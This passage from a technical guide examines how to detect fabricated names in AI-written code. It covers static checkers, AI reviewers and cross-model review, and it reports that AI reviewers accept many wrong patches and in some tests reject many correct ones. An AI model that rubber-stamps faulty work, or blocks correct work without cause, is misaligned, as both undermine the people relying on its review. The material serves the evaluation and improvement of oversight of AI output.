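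A program has to produce the report from the schema and the lists, because a model's statement that it checked a name is weak evidence. The model can invent a link as easily as a permission, or cite a real page that doesn't support its claim.

A citation can point to a real file without showing that a change was verified. In *VeeReview*, Dautovi and Wu (2026) used a language model to judge whether pull requests contained evidence of verification. Their program confirmed that any file the model cited existed, but it couldn't tell whether a cited test exercised the changed code. The program's verdicts matched human labels only 4% to 60% of the time, depending on the type of evidence, though the two human raters barely agreed with each other. Dautovi and Wu conclude that a model's judgement partly reflects how a pull request is presented.

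Human reviewers may have the same weakness. Someone in a hurry could take "Exists" to mean "correct". For example, `s3:DeleteObject` exists, but a policy for reading logs shouldn't include it.

### The Hallucination Inspector

The best direct test of a program that looks for invented names comes from Android development. Tileria, Pârțachi and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Inspector*, describe a tool for checking code that a model has updated to use a newer interface. It works in three steps:

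1. It builds a table of every class, constant and method in Android's official specification, including the methods that each class inherits.
2. It breaks the generated code into its parts and picks out the names that should be in the table.
3. It checks constants and classes directly. For a chain of calls such as `f.g().h()`, it works out what type of object `f` is, checks that this type has a method `g`, finds out what `g` returns, and then checks that for `h`.

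The third step catches real methods used on the wrong object, an error similar to putting a real Terraform block in the wrong resource type. The researchers tested the tool on code that two open models wrote for 51 updates, and compared the tool with GPT-5-mini acting as a judge.

| Checker | Code written by | Share of flags that were correct | Share of hallucinations caught |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
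| Hallucination Inspector | Qwen2.5 | 100% | 73% |
| Hallucination Inspector | Codestral | 100% | 90% |
| GPT-5-mini | Qwen2.5 | 67% | 67% |
| GPT-5-mini | Codestral | 50% | 56% |

In this small test, a reviewer could trust every warning from the tool but couldn't assume that code without warnings was sound. The tool missed some methods with a real name but the wrong parameters, and it handled callbacks (functions that other code calls later) poorly. The comparison also makes the tool look somewhat better than it should, because GPT-5-mini is a small model and current models would probably do better.

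Results in Python are less consistent. In *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation*, Miranda-Pena, Reeson and colleagues (2026) found that tools that check code without running it caught between 14% and 85% of library hallucinations, depending on the model and the benchmark. After examining errors by hand, they estimated that such tools could catch at most 48.5% to 77%, so the 85% is probably a favourable case.

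One difficulty is that Python often determines an object's type only when the program runs. Terraform's provider schema defines types in advance, and validation already uses it to do much the same job as the Hallucination Inspector. The Inspector's approach would add most where Terraform has no schema, such as for permission names and Python code deployed to cloud functions.

### AI reviewers

An AI reviewer reads and comments on a change before a person does, or in place of one. It can consider meaning as well as names, so it might question the comment about `prevent_destroy`. But current models still accept many faulty changes. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) tested three Claude 5.5 models as reviewers of 90 patches for Django, a Python web framework. All the patches had passed a benchmark's tests, but the paper counts 55 as wrong, mostly because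 they failed stricter tests. The reviewers could run code but had no internet access.

| Reviewer | Wrong patches accepted at low effort | Medium effort | High effort | Average cost at high effort |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 5.5 | 67% | 47% | 45% | $0.12 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 65% | 60% | 49% | $0.05 |
| Haiku 5.5 | 78% | 64% | 51% | $0.01 |

Higher effort settings helped, although Opus gained almost nothing above medium. At high effort, the models rejected only 6% to 11% of the correct patches, so false alarms rarely wasted people's time.

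The acceptance rates may make the models look worse than they are. For 32 of the wrong patches, the original request may not have required what the stricter test checked. Excluding those, Opus at high effort accepted 8 of 23 wrong patches, or 35%. The models also described the defect in 111 of the 290 reviews where they accepted a wrong patch. A team that reads only the verdict would miss those warnings.

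AI reviewers can also be too strict. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) cites a test in which 12 current models reviewed designs in Verilog, a language for describing computer chips. All but one missed at most 3.5% of the faulty designs, but they rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct ones. The results differ so much that neither study is a good guide to how the models would do on Terraform. Longer instructions may not help, since *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) warns that more elaborate prompts can make models criticise correct code more.

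Fabrications are a particular danger in review because the author and the reviewer may share a false belief. If a model guesses `s3:ListObjects` from the usual naming pattern, a reviewer that learned the same pattern may miss the error. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that a reviewer without an external specification can only check code against itself. Without one, two models that make the same mistakes catch little more than one model would. All five models in Churilov's study invented some of the same package names, which shows that even models from different companies can make the same mistakes.

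Familiarity with the official fix may make an AI reviewer more likely to accept wrong patches. Shen and colleagues flagged the reviews in which Opus seemed to rely on its memory of the official Django fix. Opus accepted 71% of the wrong patches in those reviews, compared with 46% in the others. Some of the gap could be because the patches in the flagged reviews were harder.

Using a different model as the reviewer helps in some cases. For *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6. Two reviews by Claude caught 43% of the errors, while one by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 caught 57%. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 did about as well as the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being the stronger reviewer. An unaudited program scored the reviews by comparing them with Korean text. Many of Claude's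 reviews were in English, which may have lowered its score.

The wrong reviewer can make code worse. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had one model correct another's solutions to 116 programming problems without running the code. Claude Opus 4.7's corrections raised the share of GPT-5.5's solutions that passed from 72% to 90%, but GPT-5.5's corrections lowered Claude's share from 91% to 83% because they broke more working solutions than they repaired.

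A second model also has gaps in its own knowledge. In Song's experiment, about 7% of the false alarms from the other companies' models appear to be claims that a real feature or tool didn't exist. Models from different companies can also make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models' errors are correlated, especially among more accurate models and those from the same developer.

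An AI reviewer therefore needs the same evidence as a person. A team can give it access to the provider schema and AWS's permission list, and require it to attach the result of each lookup. Without those lookups, it relies mostly on memory, like the model that wrote the code.

### Changes to human review

Researchers have tested few changes to human review by counting the defects that people catch. The table compares four options.

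| Change | What researchers measured | Tested for detection? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Smaller changes | Issues or defects that reviewers reported per line | Only indirectly, because nobody knew the total number of defects |
| Checklists | Whether reviewers found a security vulnerability | Yes, but not for fabrications |
| Reviewers who know the provider | Usefulness of comments from people who knew the files | No |
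| Layered review | Opinions of people who watched a demonstration | No |

An engineer can ask an agent to split its work into smaller changes, but this helps catch fabrications only if reviewers use some of the time they save for lookups. Splitting a change can also separate a policy from the program that uses it, which makes the intent check harder.

In the security experiment described earlier, a checklist added no significant benefit once reviewers knew to focus on security. A checklist for fabrications could work differently if each item requires an action. "Check the permissions" only reminds reviewers to think about permissions, whereas "open AWS's list and find each new permission" tells them to look each one up. As with any checklist, people may tick the box without doing the lookup.

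A team could use reviewers' knowledge of the provider by sending changes to access policies to someone who writes them every week, while another person who knows the project judges the intent of the changes. The specialist may become a bottleneck and won't know every service.

*Trust-Calibrated Code Review* (Heander, Sergeyuk and colleagues, 2026) proposes a layered review for large changes, developed in workshops with 17 practitioners. The reviewer starts with an overview of the whole change, then looks at each file with its risks marked, and finally reads small groups of related lines. At the file level, an AI "judge" checks facts and marks possible problems in red or yellow.

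Forty-three people watched a video of a prototype, and 63% expected it to reduce their reviewing effort. This shows that people like the idea, but nobody used the prototype to look for defects. Its design may also need changes for infrastructure code. It treats lines that have rarely changed as riskier, but an agent often puts an invented name in a new file, which has no history. The judge is also a language model, so it could make the same mistakes as the model that wrote the code. The "Not checked" rows from an automatic report would be a better signal of risk.

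### Measuring a team's own detection rate

A team can measure how well its review works by planting fabrications and counting how many its reviewers report. Waiting for enough real ones would take too long. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* gives the example of an ordinary sample of 100 items that contains only two defects, so missing one changes the detection rate by 50 percentage points.

1. Choose fabrications that pass all the team's automatic checks, such as an unsupported annotation or a false claim in a comment. Run the checks on each test change first, since the aim is to measure the reviewers.
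2. Put one fabrication in each of 20 realistic changes, and prepare a similar number of changes without any. Include some real names that look odd, to see how often reviewers reject them.
3. Tell reviewers that tests will take place over the next few months, but not which changes are tests. Make sure nobody can merge or apply a test change, even after approval.
4. Record whether the reviewer named the fabrication and whether they looked anything up. A rejection for some other reason doesn't count. In Shen and colleagues' study, only 146 of the 205 rejections of wrong patches fully named the defect that made the patch wrong.
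5. Show the reviewers the results and delete the test changes.

With only 20 planted fabrications, chance has a large effect on the detection rate, so the team should also calculate a range. The Wilson interval works well for small samples:

**(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)**

Here *p* is the share caught, *n* is the number planted, and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval.

| Caught | Detection rate | 95% interval |
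| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 of 20 | 0% | 0% to 16% |
| 6 of 20 | 30% | 15% to 52% |
| 30 of 100 | 30% | 22% to 40% |
| 60 of 200 | 30% | 24% to 37% |

A result of 6 out of 20 shows that reviewers miss many fabrications, but the test is too small to tell whether they catch one in five or half. A test this size can still reveal a large improvement. If the team started attaching lookup results and then caught 14 of 20 new fabrications, the 95% interval for the gain would run from about 9 to 62 percentage points.

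These intervals assume that each result is independent. If the same two people review all 20 changes, the true uncertainty is larger, because each person's habits affect half the results. Reviewers who know about the test may also look up names more often than usual, so the measured rate is likely to be higher than the usual rate. Spreading the test over several months and many reviewers reduces both problems.
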